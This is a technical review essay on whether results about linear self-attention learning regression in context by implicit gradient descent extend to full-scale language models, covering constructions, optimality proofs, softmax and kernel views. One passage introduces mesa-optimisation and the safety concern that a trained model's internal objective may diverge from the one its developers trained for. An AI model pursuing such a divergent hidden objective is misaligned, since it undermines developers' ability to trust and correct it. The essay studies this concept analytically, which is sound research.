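# Whether results on linear self-attention and simple regression generalise to full-scale language models

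## What are the toy results, and what would it mean for them to carry over?

In-context learning occurs when a language model gets better at a task because its input contains examples of that task, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay unchanged. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to it in 2020 with GPT-3. They had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text and nobody had designed it to learn from examples. Researchers still disagree about how it and its successors do so. One proposed answer comes from far smaller models trained on regression problems. These models appear to run gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, on the examples in their input. It is much less clear that large language models do the same.

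### Two prompts

Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo; Kenya: Nairobi; Peru: Lima; Norway:", a good language model continues with "Oslo". The three solved pairs are the demonstrations and "Norway" is the query. Without the demonstrations, the text could just as well continue with a population figure.

In in-context regression, a model predicts y for a new x from (x, y) pairs in the prompt, with a new function for each prompt. For example, if the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12), followed by the query 5, the answer is 15, because every pair obeys y = 3x. In experiments, x is usually a list of numbers, and the hidden rule is $y = w^\top x$, which multiplies each entry of x by a weight and adds up the products.

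The prompts may require different things of a model. The fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway appears often in the training text, so the demonstrations need only indicate which familiar task to perform (task recognition). The multiplier 3 is specific to this one prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs (task learning). In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) started from the uncertainty about which of these GPT-3 was doing, so they trained their own model from scratch on random linear functions of 20 variables. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, the point at which least squares recovers the function exactly, and 0.0006 with 40. Memory cannot explain these results, because even the best match among the 32 million random weight vectors seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

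Linear regression appeals to theorists because they know what a good answer looks like. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, says the set-up "deliberately removes language semantics". When the regression weights and noise are Gaussian, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) gives the best prediction, and theorists can compare a trained model's output with it.

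### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, splits its input into tokens (in text, words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each position separately.

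From the vector $e_j$ at position j, the attention layer computes a query vector $q_j$. (Every token has one; it is not the same thing as the query in the prompt.) From each position i that it draws on, it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product $k_i^\top q_j$ is a similarity score, and the layer updates the vector by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(k_i^\top q_j\big)\, v_i ,$$

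where P is a further matrix set by training. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores lifts the first weight to 0.87, but the sum remains one. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out and multiplies the values by the raw scores. Doubling the scores then doubles the output, and a negative score subtracts its value, which softmax attention cannot do within a single head.

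The "$e_j +$" in the formula is the residual connection, through which a layer adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. A vector can therefore hold a running estimate that later layers correct, so a stack of layers can resemble the steps of an iterative algorithm. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, then multiplies the result by a second matrix.

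### The toy result

Gradient descent works out how a model's error on a set of examples would change with each weight, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single linear self-attention layer can have weights that make it give the same answer to the query as a linear model after one such step on the demonstrations. It also found that training on regression prompts leads to weights of this form. The result attracted attention because it linked in-context learning, an ability nobody had planned, to a familiar algorithm, and because many readers saw in it a first example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process with its own objective.

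This linear model is implicit. It exists only in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes one prompt, and its weights are not among the transformer's own. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently proposed the same idea in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using a more elaborate construction with several layers and MLPs.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is the base optimiser, and a trained model that is itself an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser. The safety worry is that the model's objective may differ from the one the developers trained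 for. By their definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled by its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimisation algorithm.

Gradient descent qualifies under this definition because it searches through parameter settings. However, one step of fixed size is a rather limited search, and it is debatable whether a layer that only sums products "explicitly represents" a squared error. The two objectives also have little room to differ, since training and the inner process both reduce squared error on the same problems. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) presented their models as a concrete toy case of mesa-optimisation and said that the phenomenon needs more work outside such controlled settings. Even in controlled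 settings, it depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that one layer of linear attention, trained to continue sequences of the form $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, learns to take one gradient step if the data satisfy a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent.

### The differences from a language model

The setup behind the core toy result differs from a pretrained language model in at least six ways. Other experiments use setups between these two, and the table includes the most complete models from two of those experiments.

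| | Core toy result | Garg and colleagues | Follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | linear | softmax | softmax | softmax in most models |
| Layers | one | 12 | 7 | many |
| MLPs | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokens | x and y joined in one token | x and y in separate tokens | one observation per token | words or parts of words |
| Training objective | y for the query | y for every x in the prompt | next element of the sequence | next token |
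| Training data | random linear functions | random functions from one class | simulated dynamical systems | text |

Each row could matter for a different reason. The algebra that equates attention with a gradient step uses raw attention scores, so it no longer holds exactly when softmax is applied. A linear implicit model can't fit nonlinear functions unless something, perhaps an MLP, first transforms the inputs. If x and y arrive as separate tokens, an earlier layer has to combine them before a later layer can use them as a training pair.

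Critics have pressed hardest on the difference in training objective. Training a model only on regression prompts directly rewards it for learning from demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves wrote in the follow-up that this regime "forced" in-context learning, and they moved to next-element prediction for that reason. Their sequences were still synthetic and made of continuous vectors, and only the last column of the table involves text.

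A smaller gap is that a toy model returns one number, whereas a language model returns probabilities over a vocabulary and samples from them. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) criticises most of the theory for leaving out sampling and tokenisation. Another smaller gap is scale. Most of the experiments in the original paper used ten demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs, while each token vector in LLaMA-7B, a language model of modest size, has 4,096 entries.

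### Possible weights and actual weights

Much of the confusion about these results comes from conflating two theses, which Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The possibility thesis is that some weights make a transformer's in-context learning on a given task equivalent to gradient descent. The actuality thesis is that pretraining on text produces such weights.

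A proof by construction settles the possibility thesis for the architecture and task it covers, but it doesn't show that training would find the constructed weights. Akyürek and colleagues say explicitly that their proofs show how much capacity suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues go further, because training did arrive at the constructed weights. Shen and colleagues still treat these experiments as evidence only of possibility, because the training used regression prompts. This seems right for conclusions about language models, though it slightly understates what the experiments show, since an algorithm that training finds under one regime is a better candidate for another regime than one that has only been constructed by hand.

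The actuality thesis also has stronger and weaker forms. Shen and colleagues state it for any pretrained weights and any well-defined task, and concede that this may be too strong and that a version limited to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations would be more reasonable. One good counterexample would refute the universal claim, but the limited version could still be true despite the differences in behaviour they later found between in-context learning and gradient descent in LLaMA-7B.

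The original paper hypothesises that in-context learning in language models emerges through mechanisms similar to the one it describes. It also cautions that findings on linear self-attention will probably "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and that gradient descent may be one of many routes to in-context learning. The paper's title is better known than these caveats. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, still presents the gradient-descent constructions as work on how such models learn in context without updating their parameters.

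### Mechanism, error and training

"Carrying over" can mean three things, and a toy result may carry over in one sense and fail in another.

The claim about mechanism is that the layers hold an implicit model and improve it by gradient steps. Matching outputs are weak evidence for this, since different algorithms can give the same answers. Akyürek and colleagues measured how far a transformer's predictions lay from those of textbook algorithms. They also trained probes (small decoders) to read from the activations the quantities an algorithm would need, such as the implicit model's weight vector. In the one-layer case, von Oswald and colleagues could compare the trained weights directly with the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave the same loss. For a language model, researchers would have to identify where the implicit model sits and which loss the steps reduce, then show that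 altering the implicit model changes the answer in the predicted way. A successful probe would not be enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

Researchers disagree about how transformers solve even these toy problems. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained for in-context least squares failed once the distribution of prompts shifted, although Garg and colleagues had found their model fairly robust to such shifts. Such failures are evidence against exact least squares, which does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. They are weaker evidence against a gradient step whose size was tuned during training to one range of inputs. When von Oswald and colleagues moved the inputs outside that range, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together.

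Claims of the second kind describe how error depends on the data: the number of demonstrations, the input dimension, the noise, or task diversity (how many distinct tasks the training data contain, and how varied they are). Theory is most exact for these claims. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, cites sharp predictions of error for a single layer of linear attention when the prompt length and the number of distinct tasks grow in proportion to the input dimension, and the number of training prompts grows with its square. According to *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), toy models also reproduce some striking effects, including double descent, where error rises and then falls again as data or model size increases. Researchers can test such a claim on a language model without examining its internals, by varying the same quantity and comparing the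 curves, preferably with the prediction written down beforehand. But a matching curve is weak evidence about mechanism, because any algorithm close to the statistical optimum will produce a similar curve.

The last kind of claim is about when in-context learning appears during training, whether it appears gradually or abruptly, and what changes inside the network just before. In one experiment, von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model x and y as separate tokens. The first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the model's performance jumped to that of one gradient step, which they took as a sign that the layer had begun to merge the pairs. Testing such a claim in a language model requires checkpoints, copies of the model saved throughout pretraining, with a test of in-context learning and a search for the internal change at each one. The comparison is still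 difficult because text trains a model on many tasks at once, and average performance across tasks can look smooth even if the model learns each one abruptly.

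## What has been shown for linear self-attention trained on regression?

The main result in this toy setting is based on a short algebraic derivation showing that one layer of linear self-attention can compute the same sum as one step of gradient descent.

### One gradient step as a sum over demonstrations

Take N demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a linear model that predicts $Wx$. Its squared loss on the demonstrations is

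$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert Wx_i - y_i \rVert^2 ,$$

and the gradient of this loss is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$, so each demonstration contributes its error times its input. A step of gradient descent with learning rate h subtracts h times the gradient from W. If the model starts at W = 0, it predicts zero everywhere, each error equals $-y_i$, and the step gives

$$W_1 = \frac{h}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top .$$

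Applying these weights to a query $x_q$ gives the prediction

$$W_1 x_q = \frac{h}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

On the left, a model first learns weights and then uses them. The right side instead takes the inner product of the query with each demonstration and adds up the $y_i$ in proportion to the results, without using weights. Linear self-attention computes exactly this when the keys are the $x_i$, the query vector is $x_q$ and the values are the $y_i$.

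Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. By the first route, the gradient at zero is $\frac{1}{2}(-2 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 2) = -5$, so the step gives a weight of 5h and a prediction of 15h. By the second route, the inner products with the query are 3 and 6, and the prediction is $\frac{h}{2}(2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6)$, which is again 15h. With h = 0.4 both give 6, the correct answer for y = 2x. (Some papers leave the 1/N out of the loss. The prediction here would then be 30h, and the best h would be half as large.)

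The rate 0.4 is right for this prompt because the average squared input is 2.5, and 1/2.5 = 0.4. For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which obey the same rule, the average squared input is 5, and a rate of 0.4 gives 12 for the query 3, twice the correct answer. A trained layer has to use one rate for every prompt, so its rate is a compromise across prompts.

### The weights that carry out the step

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each demonstration is one token $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query is the token $(x_q, 0)$. For a model that starts at zero, the matrices are

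$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{h}{N}\, I .$$

The key and query matrices keep x and delete y, so the similarity score is $x_i^\top x_q$. The value matrix deletes x and reverses the sign of y, and the projection P multiplies the result by h/N. In the example, the query token (3, 0) becomes (3, −15h), and reversing the sign of the second entry gives the prediction, 15h.

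The minus sign is there because the layer also updates the demonstrations. Each $y_j$ becomes $y_j - W_1 x_j$, the error left after the first step. With h = 0.2, for instance, the first step gives a weight of 1, so the demonstrations become (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the prediction for the query is 3. A second identical layer takes another step on these new targets and adds 1.5. The total is 4.5, the same as after two steps of ordinary gradient descent.

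If the implicit model starts at nonzero weights $W_0$, the construction puts $W_0$ in the lower left corner of $W_V$, and the query token has to begin as $(x_q, -W_0 x_q)$ rather than $(x_q, 0)$. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, so many sets of weights are equivalent. Doubling one product while halving the other also leaves the output unchanged.

### The single-layer experiment

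To test whether training leads to these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear self-attention layer on prompts with ten demonstrations, each with ten inputs and one output. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution, added no noise, and used 2,048 new functions at each training step. They compared the trained layer with the constructed layer, for which they chose the single learning rate that gave the lowest average error over 10,000 functions.

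The experiment compared the trained layer with the gradient step on 10,000 validation functions. It measured the distance between their predictions, and both the distance and the cosine similarity between their implicit weight vectors. The layer's output is linear in the query, so its weight vector is simply the derivative of the output with respect to the query. Over five random seeds, the trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step, and the weight vectors aligned almost perfectly.

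They had to remove the scaling ambiguity before comparing and averaging the trained and constructed matrices, so they divided the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied $PW_V$ by the same number. The trained matrices then looked the same as the constructed ones, which explains why the average of the two worked equally well.

Tests outside the training range help distinguish a gradient step of fixed size from least squares. If every input in the earlier example doubles and the rule stays the same, the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query is 6. Least squares still fits y = 2x and predicts 12, but a gradient step with h = 0.4 predicts 48. The trained layer behaved like the gradient step when the researchers stretched the inputs or the hidden weights, and when they drew the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The researchers also applied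 the trained layer repeatedly to its own output. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly at the rate that was best for a single step. When every update was scaled to 0.75 of its size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps.

### The best that one layer can do

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that implementing one step of gradient descent is the global optimum, meaning that no other weights give a lower average training loss. They assume a single head of linear self-attention, tokens that join x and y, inputs and hidden regression weights drawn from standard Gaussian distributions, and Gaussian noise on y.

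Their proof starts from the fact that ridge regression is the best possible predictor for such data. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weight vector and the ridge solution. The layer cannot reach that solution, because ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the inputs in the prompt, and a single linear layer can only add up products of token entries. Standard Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the closest it can come is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$. The best multiple is

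$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{w}^\top \sum_i y_i x_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \sum_i y_i x_i \rVert^2\big]} ,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the ridge solution. This is the ordinary regression coefficient for predicting the ridge weights from $\sum_i y_i x_i$.

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied noiseless prompts whose inputs are Gaussian with any covariance. The optimal layer then takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix suited to the input distribution. With n demonstrations, a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ gets the step size

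$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k} .$$

With very many demonstrations, the step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so the layer takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary less. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few demonstrations. For example, for two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, the ideal step sizes with an unlimited prompt are 1 and 10. With ten demonstrations, the formula gives about 0.83 and 4.5. The step shrinks more in the low-variance direction because ten examples provide little information about it.

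By the same formula, even the best single step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the variance of the targets unexplained when all d input directions have variance 1 and there is no noise. With 20 input directions and 20 demonstrations, that is 51 per cent. The 12-layer model of Garg and colleagues had a normalised error of 0.02 in the same setting, and a single linear layer would need more than 1,000 demonstrations to match it. The larger toy models therefore can't be computing just one gradient step of this sort.

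Ahn and colleagues also have results for models with several layers, but these are weaker for deeper models. For more than two layers, their proofs concern critical points, which are weight settings where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point may be the global minimum, a poorer local minimum, or a saddle point that training can still escape.

| Layers | Input covariance | Restriction on the weights | What the proof covers |
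|---|---|---|---|
| one | any | none | a global minimum, equal to one preconditioned step |
| two | identity | layers update only y; symmetric matrices | a global minimum, equal to two steps with a separate rate for each coordinate |
| any number | any | layers update only y | critical points where every step uses the inverse covariance |
| any number | any | layers may also transform x in a limited way | critical points that resemble GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs |

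The last two rows also assume that the covariance of the hidden weights is the inverse of the covariance of the inputs. The proofs show only that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small within the described family of weights, so it may never reach exactly zero. The training loss also has other critical points, and this work does not show that they correspond to similar algorithms. In three-layer experiments, training approached the points that the theory describes, with a loss close to zero, which suggests that they are global minima.

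### Does training reach the optimum?

Even for one layer, the training loss is non-convex, so training could in principle get stuck before reaching a global minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow on a single linear layer converges to a global minimum from a suitable random initialisation. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and the proof applies it to the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible prompts. Actual training takes finite steps on a finite sample of prompts.

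In some of their single-head runs, von Oswald and colleagues saw almost no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly to that of gradient descent. With two heads, all ten seeds they plotted converged quickly. The task and the final loss were the same in both cases, so the plateau depends on how the layer parameterises the solution and on the random starting weights. An abrupt improvement in a larger model therefore may not mean that the model has found a new kind of algorithm.

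In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) replaced the unlimited supply of prompts with T distinct regression tasks, each used for one training step. With d inputs, the layer has $d^2$ free parameters. In the worst case, when the inputs vary equally in every direction, its excess error over the optimum falls roughly as $d^2/T$. The bound on this error is much lower when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound for large T no longer depends on d and is of order $(N^2 + \log^2 T)\,\log T / T$, where N is the number of demonstrations.

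This theorem comes with a simplification. Wu and colleagues train the preconditioning matrix directly and not the separate key, query, value and projection matrices, which makes the problem convex. They leave the original parameterisation for future work. There is some experimental support for it from von Oswald and colleagues, who trained ordinary linear layers on fixed sets of as few as 128 tasks and still found weights close to their construction. (Task diversity has larger effects in models that have enough capacity to memorise tasks.)

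### Prompts unlike the training prompts

The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained layer tolerates a change in how the prompt's labels are generated, even if the labels are not an exact linear function of the inputs. It also tolerates a query drawn from a different distribution than the demonstrations. But it fails under covariate shift, when the inputs of the whole prompt come from a new distribution.

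Adding more demonstrations does not fix this failure. In a long prompt, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches the covariance of the prompt's inputs times the true weight vector. The layer then multiplies by the inverse of the training covariance. If the two covariances match, they cancel and leave the true weights. If every input is twice as large as in training, the prompt's covariance is four times the training covariance, so the layer's answer is four times the correct one, as in the earlier example where the step gave 48 instead of 12.

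Zhang and colleagues examined whether training on varied inputs helps by letting the covariance differ from one training prompt to the next. They proved that training still converges to a global minimum, but that the trained layer performs poorly on new prompts because its single matrix cannot adapt to the covariance of each prompt. The large nonlinear transformers in their experiments were more robust, so this failure of the linear layer does not carry over even to bigger toy models.

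The number of demonstrations also matters, since n appears in the formula for the best step size. Wu and colleagues analysed a layer trained on prompts with N demonstrations and tested on prompts with M. If M is close to N, the layer's average error is of the same order as that of optimally tuned ridge regression. If M is much smaller than N, the layer's error can be larger, by an amount that depends on the inputs. When the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction is proportional to $i^{-a}$ with a > 1, the error of ridge regression is of order $M^{1/a}/M$ and the layer's is of order $N^{1/a}/M$. For a = 2 and a test prompt a hundredth as long as the training prompts, the layer's error is about ten times that of ridge regression, ignoring constant factors.

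A single step can rival ridge regression here, though it left half of the variance unexplained above, because Wu and colleagues assume that the variance of the signal is at most of the same order as the variance of the noise. Under this condition, the matrix that ridge regression inverts is nearly predictable in advance. It is close to a multiple of the known covariance in directions with plenty of data, and elsewhere the penalty dominates, so a fixed preconditioner is a good substitute. Without noise, ridge regression becomes least squares and recovers the function exactly once there are as many demonstrations as inputs, which one step can't do.

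The noiseless case also shows how much a change in prompt length can increase the error. Suppose a layer is trained on 40 demonstrations, each with 20 standard Gaussian inputs, and averages over however many demonstrations it receives. Its best learning rate is 40/61, or about 0.66. This rate is too high for a prompt with only ten demonstrations, where the expected squared error is 1.02 times the variance of the targets, slightly worse than always predicting zero. A layer trained for ten demonstrations would have an error of 0.68 times the variance.

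### Where the step starts

All these results assume that the hidden weights average zero, so the best guess without any demonstrations is zero. This would seldom be true for a model trained on real data. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) draws the hidden weights from a Gaussian distribution with a non-zero mean $w_\star$. If the slopes in the one-dimensional example average 2, a sensible first guess for the query 3 is 6, but the query token still contains a zero in the place for y.

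Their benchmark is one gradient step that starts at $w_\star$. In experiments with ten inputs and ten demonstrations, linear self-attention matched this benchmark only for $w_\star = 0$. For other values, the gap grew about linearly with the squared length of $w_\star$. Adding heads lowered the loss up to 11 heads, one more than the number of inputs, but did not close the gap. They prove that further heads cannot help. The gap closed, even with a single head, when they filled the empty place in the query token with a trainable linear guess $w^\top x_q$.

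The linear growth is expected, because the error that remains after a step from zero is proportional to the average squared length of the hidden weight vector, and a non-zero mean adds $\lVert w_\star \rVert^2$ to this average. If the step starts at $w_\star$, only the deviations from the mean remain to be learned. The experiments therefore show that the plain layer lacks a good starting point. The title claims rather more than this, since a layer that takes a step from zero still performs gradient descent, though from a worse starting point.

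One of their theorems is harder to accept. It states that with unlimited demonstrations and $w_\star \neq 0$, the training loss of linear self-attention has no non-trivial stationary point. Yet in their setting, with standard Gaussian inputs, no noise and a prompt that grows without limit, one gradient step from zero with learning rate 1 recovers the hidden weights exactly, whatever the mean of those weights. The loss is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient should be zero too. The experiments on short prompts do not depend on this theorem and are the better evidence.

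Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to rate the similarity of two sentences from ten labelled examples. Including initial guesses from a small separate model in the prompt reduced the error of both. This is weak evidence about gradient descent, because a second model's guess is useful extra information for almost any prediction method.

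### Could the layer have learned anything else?

Wu and colleagues show that a single linear self-attention layer with some of its weights fixed at zero can compute exactly the functions that one gradient step with a matrix step size can compute. A sceptic could use this result to object that the experiments were bound to find a gradient step, because the layer could not have learned anything else.

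Without those fixed zeros the layer has a few more options. Since its output depends on the demonstrations only through products of token entries, its prediction has the form

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \big(a^\top x_i + b\, y_i\big)\big(x_i^\top A\, x_q + y_i\, c^\top x_q\big),$$

where training sets the matrix A, the vectors a and c, and the number b. Multiplying this out gives three kinds of term. Those with one factor of $y_i$ combine into $\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top B\, x_q$ with $B = bA + ac^\top$, which is a preconditioned gradient step from zero. The others contain either no y at all or $y_i^2$, and they stay the same if the hidden function changes sign, although the correct answer then changes sign too. When a function and its negative are equally likely, as in these experiments, such terms can only add error.

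So the best layer of this type must take a preconditioned gradient step, and only the matrix B is left to determine. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, the inputs all have the same distribution and are symmetric around zero, so the best B is a multiple of the identity matrix. The architecture and symmetry therefore determine the optimum except for that multiple, which is the learning rate.

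The objection is therefore largely right about the form of the optimum. The experiments also show that ordinary training reaches it from random weights, with finite steps and sometimes from a small set of tasks, and that the useless terms shrink during training. The long plateaus show that neither result was certain in advance. When the inputs have unequal variance, the model has more to learn, because the preconditioner then has to encode the input distribution. But none of this shows that a network able to implement other algorithms would learn gradient descent instead of them.

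Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear target functions with nonlinear ones, such as neural networks with random weights, and found that the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use any richer structure in the targets. They defend studying such restricted models by arguing that a large language model has to handle many tasks at once and may have little capacity for each. This is a reasonable motive for the research, but a claim about language models would need evidence from those models.

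The computation in a single layer can be described as either a gradient step or kernel smoothing. When the weights start at zero, every initial prediction is zero, so the first gradient step reduces to summing the products $y_i x_i^\top$. The resulting prediction is also a form of kernel smoothing, an older statistical method that averages known y values, weighted by the similarity of their inputs to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues accept this equivalence for a single layer, but reply that the smoothing view leaves out what happens in deeper models, where each layer acts on the residuals left by the previous one.

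## Do the results survive softmax attention, more layers and MLPs?

The single-layer result depends on leaving out softmax, further layers and MLPs. Researchers have added these parts back while still using regression problems (with one exception, a classification task), which makes it easier to attribute changes in behaviour to the architecture.

### Softmax in place of raw scores

Von Oswald and colleagues repeated their single-layer experiment with softmax attention. With one head, the trained layer had a higher loss than one step of gradient descent, and tuning the learning rate and initialisation made no significant difference. Adding a second head lowered the loss sharply and brought the layer's implicit model much closer to that of gradient descent, but the match was still worse than with linear attention.

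Their explanation starts from the fact that the exponential of a small score s is about 1 + s. With N demonstrations, softmax therefore gives demonstration i a weight of about

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(1 + s_i - \bar{s}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A gradient step needs weights proportional to $s_i$ alone. The 1 adds the plain average of all the y values to the prediction, whatever the query is, and a second head can subtract it again. For example, softmax turns scores of 0.1 and −0.1 into weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A head with the opposite scores produces 0.45 and 0.55, and the difference between the two heads is 0.10 and −0.10, the same as the raw scores. The trick works less well for large scores. Scores of 1 and −1 give a difference of 0.76 and −0.76.

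The trained weights showed this kind of cancellation. Each head's key-query matrix had off-diagonal entries that the construction lacks, but they were nearly equal and opposite in the two heads, so the sum of the two matrices was close to diagonal.

Subtracting one head from the other does not remove $\bar{s}$, so the pair of heads takes a gradient step on inputs with their average removed. This would make sense for functions with an intercept, but it wastes some information here because every function in the experiment passes through the origin. This may explain part of the remaining gap.

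Most transformers also use LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the entries of each token vector to a standard mean and variance. When von Oswald and colleagues placed it before a linear attention layer, the loss rose and the layer matched gradient descent less closely. Extra heads did not help much. They suggest that LayerNorm discards information about the inputs and targets. For example, the two-entry tokens (1, 2) and (2, 4) both become (−1, 1), although longer vectors lose less information. LayerNorm did help on inputs much larger than those in training, where the layer outperformed gradient descent.

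The argument about two heads treats the linear part of the exponential as the useful part. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, though they study a different problem. They pass a set of tokens through an attention layer with fixed weights, fit a ridge regression from the outputs to a target for each token, and calculate the error on those same tokens. On purely random inputs, this error is higher than for a regression on the raw tokens. The gap disappears, and can even reverse, if the tokens contain a signal related to the target and the attention weights align with it. However, a stronger signal lowers the error by almost nothing if the nonlinearity has no linear component, as with the cosine. The set-up doesn't involve learning from demonstrations, and a low error on the data used for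 fitting doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. The result describes how much usable information nonlinear attention preserves, but doesn't establish which algorithm a trained layer runs.

### Separate tokens and the copying layer

Von Oswald and colleagues also proved that one attention layer, linear or softmax, can combine x and y from separate tokens if each token includes a positional encoding. The x token attends to the next position and copies y into its own vector.

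A two-layer model trained with inputs and targets in separate tokens matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Its first layer also grew more sensitive to the neighbouring token during training. Together, these results suggest that the first layer copies the neighbouring token and only the second takes a gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as it did with each input and target joined in one token.

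Training failed when both layers used linear attention, and succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. The proof covers linear attention too, so suitable weights exist, but training did not find them. This is plausibly because copying needs a weight of one on a single position and zero everywhere else. Softmax comes close to this whenever one score is well above the rest, whereas linear attention needs every score to be exactly right. Softmax therefore makes a gradient step harder to implement, but makes the copying that prepares for it easier to learn. Von Oswald and colleagues call these findings preliminary and relate them to induction heads, a copying mechanism found in language models.

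### Softmax attention as a kernel method

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) take a different approach in *Softmax > Linear*, keeping the exponential and asking what kind of model it fits. They study classification, so they change the task and the loss as well as the attention. Their prompts contain points on a unit sphere, each labelled with the class of the nearest of several hidden prototypes. In the main experiments, a single attention layer with one head has to predict the class of the query from 100 demonstrations, with five classes and five dimensions.

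Their explanation uses kernels. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and is equal to the inner product of two feature vectors, $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$. If the implicit model is linear in the features rather than in x itself, one gradient step from zero gives the query the class scores

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, k(x_i, x_q),$$

where $y_i$ is now a vector with a one in the position of the correct class. This is the sum that linear attention computes, with a kernel in place of $x_i^\top x_q$. For vectors of length one, $\exp(x_i^\top x_q / \sigma^2)$ is a multiple of the Gaussian kernel, which falls off with distance at a rate set by the width σ. So the numerators in softmax attention are kernel values. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the denominator as part of a learning rate that adapts to the context:

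$$\eta(X) \propto \frac{n}{\sum_i \exp(x_i^\top x_q / \sigma^2)} .$$

The rate is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the query.

A kernel step with two fitted numbers, the width and a constant in the learning rate, closely matched trained softmax layers prompt by prompt in loss, confidence and the probability of the correct class. Some trained layers instead attended to the demonstrations furthest from the query and ruled out those demonstrations' labels.

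Softmax attention also outperformed linear attention on this task. A kernel step with a tuned width and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. A softmax layer with an untuned width gained little from the adaptive rate. Most of the advantage in accuracy therefore comes from fitting the width. Linear attention did badly on classes that occupy a small region, because many fairly similar points from a neighbouring class could outweigh the few closest to the query.

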